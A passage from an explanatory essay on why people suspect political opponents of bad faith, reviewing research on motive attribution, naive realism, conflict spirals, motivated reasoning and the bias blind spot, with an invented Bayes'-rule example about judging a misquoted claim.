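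In a fourth study, 498 Israelis explained why a typical Palestinian would support the rocket attacks. Those who gave more weight to hatred were less willing to negotiate and less likely to say they would vote for a peace deal, but the correlations were modest, at −0.23 and −0.15. The researchers had asked some participants to imagine how a typical Palestinian thinks, and others to imagine how that person cares for their family and feels the death of a loved one. Waytz and colleagues report in their supplement that neither exercise changed the explanations. Across the whole sample, 91% chose hatred over love.

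### A prize for the right answer

Waytz and colleagues had more success when they offered money for accuracy. In their fifth study, 331 American partisans rated their own party's motives and then the other party's. Before the second rating, the researchers told a randomly chosen half that $12 would go to the participant whose answers best matched what members of the other party had said about their own motives.

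| Ratings out of 7 | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents' motives, no prize | 3.89 | 5.27 |
| Opponents' motives, prize offered | 4.70 | 4.35 |
| People's ratings of their own party | 4.66 | 4.09 |

A small chance of winning $12 reversed the usual pattern and moved the guesses close to how partisans described their own side (bottom row). About four fifths of the participants were Democrats, though, so that row mostly reflects how Democrats described themselves.

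The most hopeful reading is that people have a fairly accurate picture of their opponents and don't bother to use it. But the prize also changed the question, because winning meant guessing what opponents would say about themselves. Someone convinced that the other party is motivated by hatred, and that its members would never admit it, should have answered "love" to win the money, even though their own view hadn't changed.

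Other answers in the same study suggest that some minds did change. People offered the prize were more optimistic about settling political issues (3.52 against 3.14 out of 7) and less inclined to think that the other party's members could never change. Both differences were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The prize had no reliable effect on willingness to negotiate.

Hughes and Stewart (2025) replicated the basic pattern in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*. They say nobody had done so in the decade after 2014. They surveyed 635 American partisans in December 2018 and another 641 in 2019, then surveyed 500 of the second group again three months later. All three times, people attributed better motives to their own party than to the other, and the effect was slightly larger than in the first American study by Waytz and colleagues. Hughes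 and Stewart did not repeat the test with the prize, so that result still rests on one experiment.

They also measured how threatened people felt by the other party, for example by asking whether it held too many positions of power. People who felt more threatened rated the other party's motives more harshly, but did not rate their own party's motives more generously. The researchers did not manipulate threat, so the link could run either way, and people who believe the other party hates them have good reason to feel threatened.

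### More stupid than evil

Waytz and colleagues offered participants only two explanations, one of which was hatred, so participants could not answer that the other side was badly informed or foolish. The newspaper columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that conservatives think liberals are stupid and liberals think conservatives are evil. Hartman, Hester and Gray (2022) tested his claim in *People See Political Opponents as More Stupid Than Evil*.

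The four studies used twelve unflattering descriptions, which Americans applied to both their own side and the other. Six concerned intelligence: not smart, irrational, not thinking clearly, illogical, not appreciating facts, and impossible to reason with. The other six concerned morality, including having bad intentions, being willing to harm others and not caring about others. In the first study, participants estimated how many liberals and how many conservatives each phrase fitted. In the second, North Carolina residents used the phrases to explain how each group had voted on six amendments to the state constitution. The last two studies asked about the average Democrat and the average Republican. The third study used a representative sample.

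| Ratings out of 7 | Participants | Opponents: unintelligent | Opponents: immoral | Own side: unintelligent | Own side: immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives in general | 481 | 4.44 | 3.67 | 2.75 | 2.46 |
| Reasons for voting as they did | 360 | 4.18 | 3.19 | 2.34 | 1.88 |
| The average Democrat or Republican, representative sample | 633 | 4.35 | 3.98 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| The average Democrat or Republican, online sample | 176 | 4.87 | 4.18 | 2.33 | 2.16 |

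All four groups rated their opponents as more unintelligent than immoral. This was true on both the left and the right, so Krauthammer was wrong about liberals. Hartman and colleagues found the same in May 2020, when they asked 329 people about the parties' reactions to the coronavirus pandemic.

In the representative sample, partisans saw almost as big a moral difference between the two sides as an intellectual one. They rated opponents 3.98 for immorality, which is the middle of the scale, and their own side 1.89. The gap between the two sides was 2.1 points for immorality and 2.35 points for lack of intelligence. The paper's title can easily suggest that people think their opponents are decent but unintelligent, but Hartman and colleagues conclude only that people are somewhat reluctant to call opponents immoral and more ready to call them stupid.

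Their "unintelligent" scale also combines explanations that a naive realist would keep separate. "Not smart" means a lack of ability, but "irrational" and "can't be reasoned with" could describe an intelligent person whose ideology distorts their thinking, which is what people usually mean by bias. So Hartman and colleagues show that partisans criticize their opponents' thinking more often than their character, but not whether partisans mostly blame stupidity or prejudice. None of the twelve phrases describes a lack of information, which is the most forgiving explanation. None describes lying either, though "have bad intentions" comes fairly close.

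### How the question changes the answer

Opinion polls had already given contradictory results. The Pew Research Center found that 55% of Republicans thought Democrats more immoral than the average American, while 36% thought them more unintelligent. Among Democrats judging Republicans, the figures were 47% and 38%. Both results are the reverse of Hartman's. But an Axios poll that let people tick any adjectives they liked found that both parties chose "ignorant" more often than "evil" for each other. Hartman and colleagues suspect that Pew's comparison with the average American caused the difference, because about half of politically aligned Americans belong to the other side, and it is hard to know who respondents had in mind. They leave the discrepancy unresolved.

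The studies also asked different kinds of questions. Hartman and colleagues mostly asked what opponents are like, while Waytz and colleagues asked why the opposing group engages in conflict, or why its members support attacks that kill people. People are more likely to mention hatred when asked about rocket attacks than when asked about the average Republican. An accusation of bad faith is closer to what Waytz asked about, since the accuser is explaining a particular act in a dispute. Yet when Hartman's North Carolina participants explained a particular act, voting, they rated their opponents' immorality at 3.19, the lowest score of the four studies. Voting is a much milder act than bombing, and misrepresenting somebody's view probably lies in between.

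Suspicion may also depend on who the opponents are. Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2022), in *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy*, surveyed 2,200 Americans about how much people value principles such as elections free of fraud. In their first study, Democrats and Republicans both rated the importance of these principles at about 90 out of 100. Democrats expected the average Republican to rate them 32 points lower than the average Democrat would, and Republicans expected the average Democrat to rate them 40 points lower than the average Republican would. When the researchers asked about members of Congress two months later, the expected gap was 38 points among Democrats and still 40 among Republicans. Respondents thought politicians, including those in their own party, cared slightly less about democracy than voters did. People may therefore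 start out more suspicious of a distortion they hear from a party's leader than of one they hear from a neighbour.

The two parties do not always judge each other in the same way. Waytz and colleagues found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans in how they explained their opponents. In Hartman's representative sample, however, Democrats judged Republicans more harshly overall than Republicans judged Democrats. Nair, Anderson and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Polarization*, attribute Democrats' greater dislike to a belief that Republicans harm disadvantaged groups. If that is right, much of Democrats' dislike is based on a moral judgement, even though they rate Republicans higher on stupidity than on immorality.

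People also explain their opponents' views in ways that fit neither "stupid" nor "evil". In research whose abstract Ethical Psychology reposted, people on both sides of an issue thought their opponents' views rested more on emotion, and less on reasons, than their allies' views did. They inferred that these opponents wouldn't hear them out, so they were less willing to talk to them. Dorison and Minson's *You can't handle the truth!* reports four studies with 1,707 people, who overestimated how threatened their opponents felt during a disagreement. This made them more confident of persuading those opponents, and naive realism explained the effect. Someone who thinks an opponent fears their argument, and not that the opponent misunderstands it, seems to believe that the opponent can see its force. That is one of the things a person must believe before accusing somebody of evading an argument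 dishonestly.

People may also expect fairly bad motives from strangers they have no quarrel with. In the first of two experiments in *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, 323 participants read stories about fictional characters with mixed motives. They expected the characters to do something worse than the participants themselves would have preferred. People may therefore think badly of their opponents partly because they think badly of people in general, and partly because of some extra hostility.

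### Overestimating the other side's hostility

How people see an opponent's motives depends partly on how they think the opponent sees them. *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2019) studied this with short stories in which one political party tries to change a rule at the other's expense. In one story, a party wants to make a sitting governor from the other party disclose their taxes.

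The first experiment had 408 participants. Some read that their own party was taking the action and predicted how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read that the opposing party was doing it to them and said how much they disliked it. The researchers could then compare each side's predictions with the other side's actual reactions.

The predictions were far too high. Lees and Cikara report the error as an odds ratio, about 4.5 for dislike. If the other party's real average had been 50 out of 100, an error of that size would have produced an average prediction of about 82. In a better sample of 536 people, matched to the American population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and income, the error was smaller, equivalent to predicting 68 when the real average is 50. Democrats and Republicans were about equally wrong.

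People seem to overestimate how much everybody will mind, especially their opponents. Participants overestimated just as much when the story mentioned only "Party A" and "Party B". In the larger sample, some people predicted how another member of their own party would react to the opposing party's action. Those predictions were also too high, and the error was between a third and nearly half as large as the error about opponents. Similarly, partisans who predicted reactions to deceptive politicians wrongly expected strong bias from their allies as well as their opponents.

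The error did depend on conflict. When Lees and Cikara reversed the stories, so that a party gave up an advantage of its own, 499 people predicted the other side's support accurately. In a version about men and women, women overestimated how much men would object to changes that put men at a disadvantage. Men's predictions about women were roughly right, because women objected more than men did.

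The researchers also asked 212 people whether members of the other party were "purposefully obstructing" the process in the story, because predicting dislike is different from attributing a motive. Those who expected more dislike were more likely to say yes. That makes sense, because someone who expects an opponent to be furious can attribute every objection to that anger. But neither dislike nor obstruction implies deceit, since an opposition party can block a bill deliberately and openly.

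Lees and Cikara tested whether the belief about dislike causes the belief about obstruction by correcting the first. In their experiment, 1,122 people made their predictions. One group then saw only a reminder of their predictions, another also saw the other party's real average reaction, and a third saw the real averages for both parties. Ratings of obstruction were about 4 points lower out of 100 in the groups that saw real averages, and adding their own party's average made no reliable difference. The correction had a larger effect on people whose predictions were less accurate.

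The four-point effect is small, given that participants saw hard evidence that they were wrong. A week later, when 73% of them answered again, Lees and Cikara found no detectable effect on how obstructive people thought the other party was in general, though the drop-out may have left too few people to detect a small one. The result suggests that inaccurate beliefs about the other side's dislike are one cause of suspicion, but probably not the main one.

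Hartman's participants in both parties similarly overestimated how badly Democrats and Republicans think of each other. They guessed correctly that each party mostly considers the other more unintelligent than immoral, except that Republicans expected Democrats to judge them equally harshly on both.

### When disagreement turns into condemnation

Most disagreements don't lead anyone to think badly of anyone else. Minson and Dorison (2022), in *Toward a psychology of attitude conflict*, review research on the ones that do. By attitude conflict they mean a competitive disagreement about beliefs, values or preferences in which each party finds the other's position intolerable. They observe that psychologists have mostly studied its consequences, which are that people draw negative conclusions about those who hold the opposing view and dislike the idea of dealing with them. They propose three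 causes:

- outcome importance, meaning that the result matters a great deal to the people involved
- actor interdependence, meaning that each side's result depends on what the other side does
- evidentiary skew, meaning that the evidence seems to lie overwhelmingly on one side

All three are perceptions. What counts is whether people think the evidence is lopsided, and naive realism makes it easy to think so.

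Two friends who disagree about whether a film was any good might each think the evidence obvious, but the disagreement matters little and neither is bound by the other's opinion. Ana and Ben meet all three conditions. Both care about the library, the residents will reach one decision that binds them both, and Ana considers her sentence perfectly plain. Removing any of the three conditions should calm the dispute. If the council guaranteed the building's future, for instance, Ben's misreading would annoy Ana much less.

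The model fits some of the evidence. Reeder's highly involved participants were the ones who saw selfish motives, as the condition about importance predicts, and Lees and Cikara found exaggerated pessimism in competitive stories but not in cooperative ones. The condition about evidence is the most relevant to bad faith. An opponent's view needs no special explanation when the evidence seems balanced, but the more one-sided it seems, the fewer innocent explanations there are for someone who has seen it and still disagrees.

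Minson and Dorison propose the model for future research and do not claim to have tested all its parts together. It explains when people will think badly of their opponents, but doesn't predict whether they will see them as foolish or dishonest. Presumably that judgment depends on what they think the opponent knows, as Ana's suspicion of Ben did.

### The conflict spiral

Thinking that an opponent is biased can change how a person treats them, and that treatment can then make the accuser look biased. In *When disagreement gets ugly*, Kennedy and Pronin (2008) call this a "bias-perception conflict spiral" and test its links in separate studies. Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases* describes these studies.

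In one study, participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action. The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. The researchers also varied whether her position was moderate or extreme, but this had no significant effect on how biased she seemed. A moderate position therefore offers little protection against a charge of bias from somebody who holds a very different one.

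Seeing an opponent as biased can in turn lead people to act with more hostility. Kennedy and Pronin asked participants to imagine dealing with a US senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. A psychological profile described the senator as either prone to bias or relatively objective. Participants who thought the senator was biased were more likely to choose competitive tactics, such as attacking the senator's credibility, and less likely to choose cooperative ones, such as listening carefully to each point. Almost everyone preferred cooperation overall, but the preference was much weaker towards the biased senator. Because the researchers wrote the profiles, the difference must have come from the perception of bias and not from anything else about the senator's views.

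The last step in the cycle is the accuser's reaction to the opponent's behavior. When an opponent used competitive tactics instead of cooperating, people thought the opponent was more biased and unreasonable, were less hopeful of a peaceful resolution, and were more inclined to respond aggressively themselves.

Suppose Ana decides that Ben's past has made him unable to take in what she says. Instead of showing him the plan again, she writes to the residents' newsletter that nobody should rely on him about the library. Ben believes he has honestly reported what she said. He asked a question about closure and got an attack on his reputation, so he concludes that she can't defend the plan and has something to hide. When he says so publicly, Ana takes it as confirmation that he was hostile from the start. Each now has real evidence of the other's hostility, partly because of how they themselves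 acted.

The studies support each step of the cycle better than they support the whole. Participants judged people they had only read about and said what they would do, which is easier than doing it. Two people who argue for months also have chances to break the cycle that a single questionnaire can't include. Ben might apologise, or a third resident might explain the plan to him. But according to the research that Ethical Psychology reposted, people are less willing to talk to an opponent they think is ruled by emotion, and if Ana stops talking to Ben, she is unlikely to find out that he was sincere.

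Kennedy and Pronin's participants were also responding to perceived bias, which is a milder charge than dishonesty. An accusation of lying would probably speed up the spiral, because if Ben wasn't lying, he knows that Ana's accusation is false, and he may wonder, as she did, how anybody could sincerely believe it.

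## Is suspicion of opponents motivated, or a reasonable inference?

Ana could defend her suspicion of Ben as common sense. He opposes her plan, he has misreported it twice, and people who want to win an argument sometimes twist what the other side said. A sceptic might reply that she suspects him because he is on the other side, and that she would have forgiven a friend for the same mistakes.

The sceptic could be right that Ana would go easier on a friend but wrong about why. She would do so if she wanted to think well of her friends, but also if years of dealing with them had given her good reason to trust them. A double standard therefore doesn't prove bias. To prove it, researchers have to show that people's wishes changed their verdicts beyond the effect of what they already believed.

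### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

In motivated reasoning, a wish to reach a particular conclusion steers someone's thinking. Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that such wishes work through ordinary reasoning. People try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would convince a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and sometimes combine what they find into a new belief. They accept the conclusion if the case seems good enough, but if they can't build one, they often have to accept a conclusion they dislike.

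The bias lies in how people search their memory. They don't notice that they have recalled only part of what they know, or that they might have made an equally good case for the opposite view if they had wanted to reach it. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this.

In one experiment that Kunda reviews, researchers persuaded some people that caffeine was bad for their health and others that it was good for them. Those who thought it harmful remembered having had less of it recently. In another, researchers led students, most of them extraverts, to think that introversion helps people succeed academically. These students saw themselves as less extraverted than students who had heard the opposite. They still saw themselves as extraverts, though, because what they already knew about themselves limited how much their wishes could change their self-image.

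Wishes also affect how people see each other. Participants who expected to date one of three strangers watched a tape of the three talking. They liked their expected date best and rated that person's character more favourably. They also paid that person more attention, but this didn't account for the liking.

Suppose Ana would rather believe that Ben was at fault than that her own sentence was unclear. She may remember that he once exaggerated a repair bill but forget that he corrected it the next day. She has invented nothing, and a neighbour who heard only about the bill might agree with her.

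If Kunda is right, people's wishes should distort their judgments most when the evidence is open to interpretation, as evidence about motives usually is. The experiments on deceptive politicians give this prediction little support, since party did not reliably affect judgments of misleading truths more than judgments of outright lies.

Thinking harder may not prevent motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who ran the protest video experiment, explains that people's goals can influence slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions. Some researchers have found that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like the conclusion it supports.

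### The same pattern without the wish

Kunda was answering critics who had argued in the 1970s that every supposed case of motivated reasoning could be explained without appealing to motives. For example, a student who usually passes exams may blame a failure on bad luck to protect her self-esteem, but her record also makes bad luck the more likely explanation.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, made a related objection to research on partisans. Experimenters typically vary whether information suits a person's politics and attribute any difference in response to a political motive. But information that suits someone's politics also differs from information that doesn't in other ways that affect reasoning, so the experimenters can't tell whether the motive or one of these other differences produced the result.

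Kim, in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (2025), gives examples of differences other than motive that might explain why people reject a claim. An oncologist may dismiss a news story about a herbal cancer cure because of what she knows about the disease, without wanting the cure to fail. A supporter of gun control may be unmoved by the argument that handgun accidents kill few young children, because he cares more about those children than about the right to bear arms. In an experiment, both would look like partisans defending their side.

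Distrust of a speaker can also come from simple disagreement. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model in which a reliable speaker always reports the truth and an unreliable one is no more accurate than a coin flip. In this model, a listener who hears an implausible statement should become slightly more inclined to believe it, but also trust the speaker less.

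For example, suppose two listeners both think there is a 50% chance that a speaker is reliable. The speaker makes a claim that one listener considers 90% likely to be true and the other only 10%. In this model, the first listener should raise their estimate of the speaker's reliability to 64%, and the second should lower theirs to 17%. Collins and colleagues found in experiments that people revise their trust in this direction without prompting.

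So two people who disagree about the facts can end up disagreeing about who is trustworthy, even if neither wanted to. However, the model doesn't distinguish speakers who are unreliable because they are dishonest from those who are careless or badly informed, and only the dishonest ones are acting in bad faith.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much suspicion an odd restatement justifies. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a dishonest speaker is one willing to distort claims on purpose in the dispute, and an odd restatement is one that clearly departs from the original.

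Suppose a judge's priors, or starting estimates, are that 20% of opponents and 5% of allies are dishonest. Suppose also that a dishonest speaker's restatement has a 60% chance of being odd, and an honest speaker's has a 20% chance, because honest people sometimes misunderstand things.

Out of 1,000 opponents, 200 are dishonest, and 120 of those produce an odd restatement. The other 800 are honest, but 160 of them produce one too. That makes 280 odd restatements, 120 of them from dishonest speakers, or 43%. Bayes' rule does the same sum in one line:

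P(dishonest, given an odd restatement) = (0.20 × 0.60) ÷ (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.12 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.43

Among 1,000 allies, 30 dishonest speakers and 190 honest ones produce odd restatements, so an ally who produces one has only a 14% chance of being dishonest. If the same speaker produces another, the judge can repeat the calculation, starting from 43% for an opponent and 14% for an ally.

| Chance that the speaker is dishonest (invented example) | Opponent | Ally |
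|---|---|---|
| Before any restatement | 20% | 5% |
| After one odd restatement | 43% | 14% |
| After two odd restatements | 69% | 32% |
| After one, if honest speakers produce them 40% of the time | 27% | 7% |

After two identical mistakes, this judge thinks the opponent is probably dishonest and the ally probably isn't. The gap between the two estimates has grown from 15 percentage points to 37, although the judge applied the same rule to both people and had no wish to find either dishonest.

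But the judge has to give the same evidence the same weight for both speakers. A dishonest speaker is three times as likely as an honest one to make an odd restatement, so each odd restatement triples the odds that the speaker is dishonest. The priors matter less as these accumulate. After five odd restatements each, the probability of dishonesty would be 98% for the opponent and 93% for the ally.

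A biased judge might break this rule by assuming that honest opponents rarely make mistakes and honest allies often do. If the judge puts the honest error rate at 10% for opponents and 40% for allies, then after a single odd restatement the judge is 60% confident that the opponent is distorting the claim, but only 7% confident that the ally is. The judge's bias has counted against the opponent twice, once in the prior and once in a stricter reading of the same mistake. The judge might have a good reason for the different rates, such as knowing that the ally is new to the subject. Without one, the difference seems to reflect what the judge wants to believe.

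The bottom row of the table matters most for real quarrels. If honest people get a claim wrong 40% of the time, the judge should still be fairly confident that an opponent is honest after one odd restatement. People who think their own meaning is obvious will tend to underestimate how often honest people make such mistakes.

Even 43% is too high an estimate of the chance that any one restatement was deliberate, because dishonest people also make honest mistakes. If a third of their odd restatements are accidental, the chance is about 29%.

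### What the calculation needs

The arithmetic is only as good as the numbers the judge puts in. Someone who attacks a claim usually has more to gain by distorting it than someone who defends it, so it is reasonable to be warier when an opponent restates one's own view. But the same reason applies to allies when they restate the opponent's view. If Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that Ben would twist her plan, she should be about as wary when her friends tell her what Ben said. Trusting them more is favouritism unless they have a better record than he does.

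Priors can also be wrong because they rest on wrong information. Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, report that about 80% of Republicans agree that racism still exists in America, while Democrats believe only half do. About 80% of Democrats agree that most police are good people, but Republicans believe only a minority do. Alam and Gill also describe research finding that moral and emotional words made people more likely to share a tweet, and that "attack", "bad" and "blame" had the largest effect.

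Someone who learns about the other side from such tweets is working from a sample that other people picked for its nastiness. They might update correctly on every new restatement and still be badly mistaken about their opponents, even with no wish to think ill of anyone. Because they reason properly from bad evidence, neither "motivated" nor "reasonable" describes their suspicion well, and better evidence should help.

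The judge also has to have read the original claim correctly. If Ben's version of Ana's sentence was a fair reading of it, there is no distortion to explain. Ana can easily count her prior suspicion of Ben twice. She may hear a distortion partly because Ben is the speaker, and then treat that distortion as new evidence against him. To avoid this, she would have to decide what her sentence could reasonably mean before considering who repeated it.

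Finally, several pieces of evidence count separately only if they are independent. The step from 43% to 69% assumed that a speaker's second restatement was independent of the first. But an honest person who has misunderstood a claim will probably misunderstand it the same way next time. If an honest speaker repeats the mistake 80% of the time and a dishonest speaker repeats the distortion 90% of the time, the second odd restatement raises the judge's estimate that the speaker is dishonest only from 43% to 46%.

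If Ben misstates Ana's plan again after she has explained it to him, that is stronger evidence of bad faith than the first misstatement. If ten neighbours pass on the same quotation from Ben, Ana still has only one piece of evidence. His anger after she attacked him in the newsletter counts for very little, since an honest man would be angry too.

### Sides assigned at random

In *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke ran four experiments with 2,423 people who judged true and false political statements. Participants were fairly good at telling them apart, but they had a much lower threshold of evidence for accepting statements that suited their ideology than for those that didn't. This bias was unrelated to how well they could spot falsehoods, and it was larger when they felt more confident.

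Motivated reasoning would make people suspicious of their opponents, but so would a lifetime of reading different newspapers. To separate these explanations, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski created sides of their own in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, which reports two experiments with 1,411 American participants in all.

In an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a sham BuzzFeed-style personality test. The researchers then told them that the test had placed them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team, but the assignment was random. Participants judged whether statements were true, including some that flattered one country, such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece".

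People were randomly assigned to teams, so the teams did not differ in what they already knew about the two countries. Even so, people had a lower threshold for accepting statements that favoured their own team. Hubeny and colleagues conclude that people protect their identities, even new and trivial ones, by accepting statements that favour them.

This is the clearest evidence that a wish can partly shape what people believe, because the experiment removed the explanation that critics of motivated reasoning usually offer. A far-fetched alternative is that someone who believes the personality test and thinks well of herself might infer that people like her are impressive, and so that Spain probably has a fair number of Nobel winners. Participants may also have played along with the researchers' setup. Neither possibility seems likely to explain the whole result.

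This doesn't show that wishes explain most of the bias in politics. Real partisans care far more about their side than the participants cared about Team Greece, which should make the motive stronger, but they also differ far more in what they know. The participants also judged facts about countries, not whether somebody had lied. Still, "our opponents twisted our words" suits one's own side, so people probably need less evidence to accept it than to accept the same charge against an ally.

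### Evidence in a hostile setting

Kim used random assignment differently, to make real partisans angrier at each other before observing how they handled evidence. The topic was whether the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law known as Obamacare, was raising or lowering healthcare costs. Kim chose costs because Democrats and Republicans agree that they matter, so a difference in values is less likely to explain the results.

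In the first experiment, which involved no provocation, about 1,500 people read either an unrelated article or one of four articles for or against the law, with strong or weak evidence. Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the evidence they read, even when it went against their own party's position, and on average the gap between the parties' attitudes to the law narrowed by about four percentage points. When Kim questioned some of them again 80 and 160 days later, most of the effects had faded, but no faster for unwelcome evidence than for welcome evidence.

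In the second experiment, 4,506 people wrote a short piece before reading an article. Some wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party. The others wrote about why they preferred it and what they disliked about the other party, which made them feel six or seven points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 100. The articles about the law came in a civil and an uncivil version. Both gave the same facts, but the uncivil version added insults, such as calling the Trump administration "irresponsible and despicable".

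| Average change of attitude towards the evidence (percentage points) | Self-critical task and civil article | Hostile task, insults, or both |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that suited the reader's party | 4 | 7 |
| Evidence that went against it | 6 | 3 |

Hostility roughly halved the effect of unwelcome evidence and nearly doubled the effect of welcome evidence. Republicans who had written about their dislike of Democrats did not respond to a civil article defending the law, which moved the self-critical Republicans by six points. In the hostile conditions, Democrats and Republicans who read the same article ended up, on average, five points further apart than those who read nothing about the law.

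Kim compared these changes with a simulation of how unbiased people using Bayes' rule would have responded. The changes matched the simulation closely in the calm conditions but poorly in the hostile ones, which suggests that partisans can update reasonably but sometimes don't.

The effect of the insults alone would be weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because a reader might reasonably trust an article less if its author calls people idiots, as in the model that Collins and colleagues describe. The effect of the writing task is harder to explain that way, since the task told people nothing new about healthcare and they did it before they saw the article. A supporter of the Bayesian view might answer that the task reminded people of good reasons to distrust the other party. But Kunda would call that motivated reasoning, because she argues that wishes change people's judgments by changing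 what they recall. The two theories are hard to separate here, and more experiments like this one might not separate them.

Kim recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, and tested hostility on only one issue. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The study measured opinions about a law, so applying the result to a quarrel over how someone restated a claim requires extrapolation. "That isn't what I said" is evidence too, and an angry opponent may well be slower to accept it. The opponent will then look like someone who heard the correction and ignored it.

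### Whether blame is fair-minded

An accusation of bad faith is a form of blame, and researchers disagree about how fair people are when they blame. Alam and Gill describe both sides. In one well-known experiment, participants judged a man who sped home in a rainstorm and caused an accident. They held him more responsible if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he wanted to hide an anniversary present for them. One interpretation is that participants disliked the cocaine user and exaggerated his responsibility. The other is that a person who leaves cocaine on his parents' table probably drives more recklessly too, so participants drew a sensible conclusion from the little they knew. This second interpretation is the Bayesian objection applied to a case that doesn't involve political parties.

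Theorists who see suspicion of opponents as a reasonable inference think that people generally weigh blame fairly, considering whether an act was intentional and what reasons the person had. Alam and Gill accept that people base blame on these considerations. In their example, a man interrupts a woman. Observers may conclude that he doesn't respect women, but will blame him less if they learn that he is deaf in one ear and didn't hear her.

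But they don't extend this optimism to politics. They think bias almost certainly shapes how partisans blame the opposing party, because partisans want to protect their self-image and win elections. In their view, this bias affects what people perceive as wrong, whether they consider excuses, and which reasons they assume when several would fit. They also point out that partisans mostly blame opponents for beliefs and intentions, which are harder to observe than actions and so leave more room for error.

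Alam and Gill present these as predictions from a theory, and some evidence supports them. In an experiment they describe, people read about a double murderer, Robert Harris, and argued either as prosecutors or as defence lawyers. Some also read about his brutal childhood. After the role play, the researchers asked participants for their personal opinions. Among those who knew about the childhood, former defenders blamed Harris less than former prosecutors did, especially if they had argued that his past limited his freedom to act otherwise. Much as Kunda would expect, people had used material the researchers gave them to persuade themselves of the view they had been asked to defend.

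Roese (2025) reports a similar effect with real politicians. In two experiments, 1,927 Americans considered disasters that had never happened, such as a nuclear attack, under Presidents Trump and Biden. People blamed a president more if the disaster had supposedly come close to happening, and this effect was stronger when they opposed him. Roese suggests that opponents tend to think about how nearly it happened, while supporters think about the fact that it didn't. Each thought is reasonable by itself. In the same way, people can judge an opponent's restatement by how wrong it was and an ally's by whether the ally meant well, without noticing that they have changed the question.

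### How often the accusation is right

No researcher has measured how many accusations of bad faith are correct. In the worked example, the accuser starts with a 20% estimate that the speaker is dishonest. After one odd restatement, such an accuser will be right more often than wrong only if dishonest speakers make such restatements more than four times as often as honest ones. If dishonest speakers make them 60% of the time, honest speakers must make them less than 15% of the time. An accuser who starts at 5%, as with an ally, would need a ratio of more than 19 to one.

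The best clue about how often honest people misstate their opponents' arguments comes from *The straw man effect* (Yeomans, 2022). In this study, also about Obamacare, partisans on both sides described the most common arguments for and against the law, with a financial incentive to be accurate. Yeomans then used language-processing software to compare these descriptions with the arguments that the law's real supporters and opponents gave.

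The partisans had limited success in putting themselves in their opponents' position and in telling genuine arguments from imitations. People who knew more about politics described their own side's arguments better, but not the other side's.

This game paid people for accuracy, so deliberately caricaturing the other side would only have lost them money. Most of the errors were therefore presumably honest. By contrast, when Waytz and colleagues offered a $12 prize, people's guesses about their opponents' motives did move closer to what the opponents said. Perhaps people can correct an uncharitable guess if they have a reason to try, but can't produce arguments they have never properly heard.

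Yeomans's result on political knowledge undermines a common argument for bad faith, that the opponent is too well informed to have misunderstood. A politician or columnist may know a lot about health policy and still have a poor idea of why anybody disagrees. The result on recognising genuine arguments is a problem for the accuser too, because someone who can't reliably tell a real opposing argument from an imitation is poorly placed to say that an ally's summary of the other side is fair.

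The imitations also tended to be less extreme than the real arguments. This seems at odds with the finding by Robinson and colleagues that people exaggerate how far apart the two sides are, although in that research people guessed where opponents stood on a scale instead of writing down what they would say. A restatement can be unfaithful because it is too mild, and its target may still complain that it leaves out the point.

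Yeomans's participants described a national debate, which is harder than repeating a sentence somebody has just said. People in an argument also want to win it, and nobody pays them to be fair. So the result doesn't show how often honest speakers distort a particular claim, and it doesn't rule out that many public distortions are deliberate. But it makes an honest error rate below 15% hard to believe when opponents summarise each other's reasons. If honest people misstated those reasons as often as dishonest people did, a distortion would not be evidence of dishonesty, and the accuser should stay at 20%.

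An accusation based on one odd restatement is therefore probably wrong more often than right, even if the accuser has good reason to trust opponents less than allies. An accusation is more likely to be right when the speaker has repeated the distortion after a clear correction, or has cut a quotation in a way that reverses its meaning, because honest people seldom do those things.

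## Why is this bias hard to notice in oneself?

Ana could accept everything researchers have found about how partisans judge their opponents and still feel sure she is judging Ben fairly. People see bias more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. This is probably partly because people want to think well of themselves. Another reason is that when people honestly check their own thinking for bias, they tend to examine their conscious thoughts, where bias doesn't show.

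### How people rate themselves

Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), described eight well-documented biases to 24 Stanford students. These included the hostile media effect and the habit of taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions used the words "tendency" or "effect" instead of "bias". The students rated how strongly they showed each one, and how strongly the average American did, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly).

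Students at a prestigious university might reasonably think they reason better than the average American. So the next year the researchers asked 30 students in the same course to compare themselves with their average classmate. The students also rated three ordinary failings: procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take.

| Average rating out of 9 | Themselves | Other people |
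|---|---|---|
| Eight biases, compared with the average American | 5.31 | 6.75 |
| Eight biases, compared with the average classmate | 5.05 | 5.85 |
| Three ordinary failings, compared with the average classmate | 5.68 | 5.05 |

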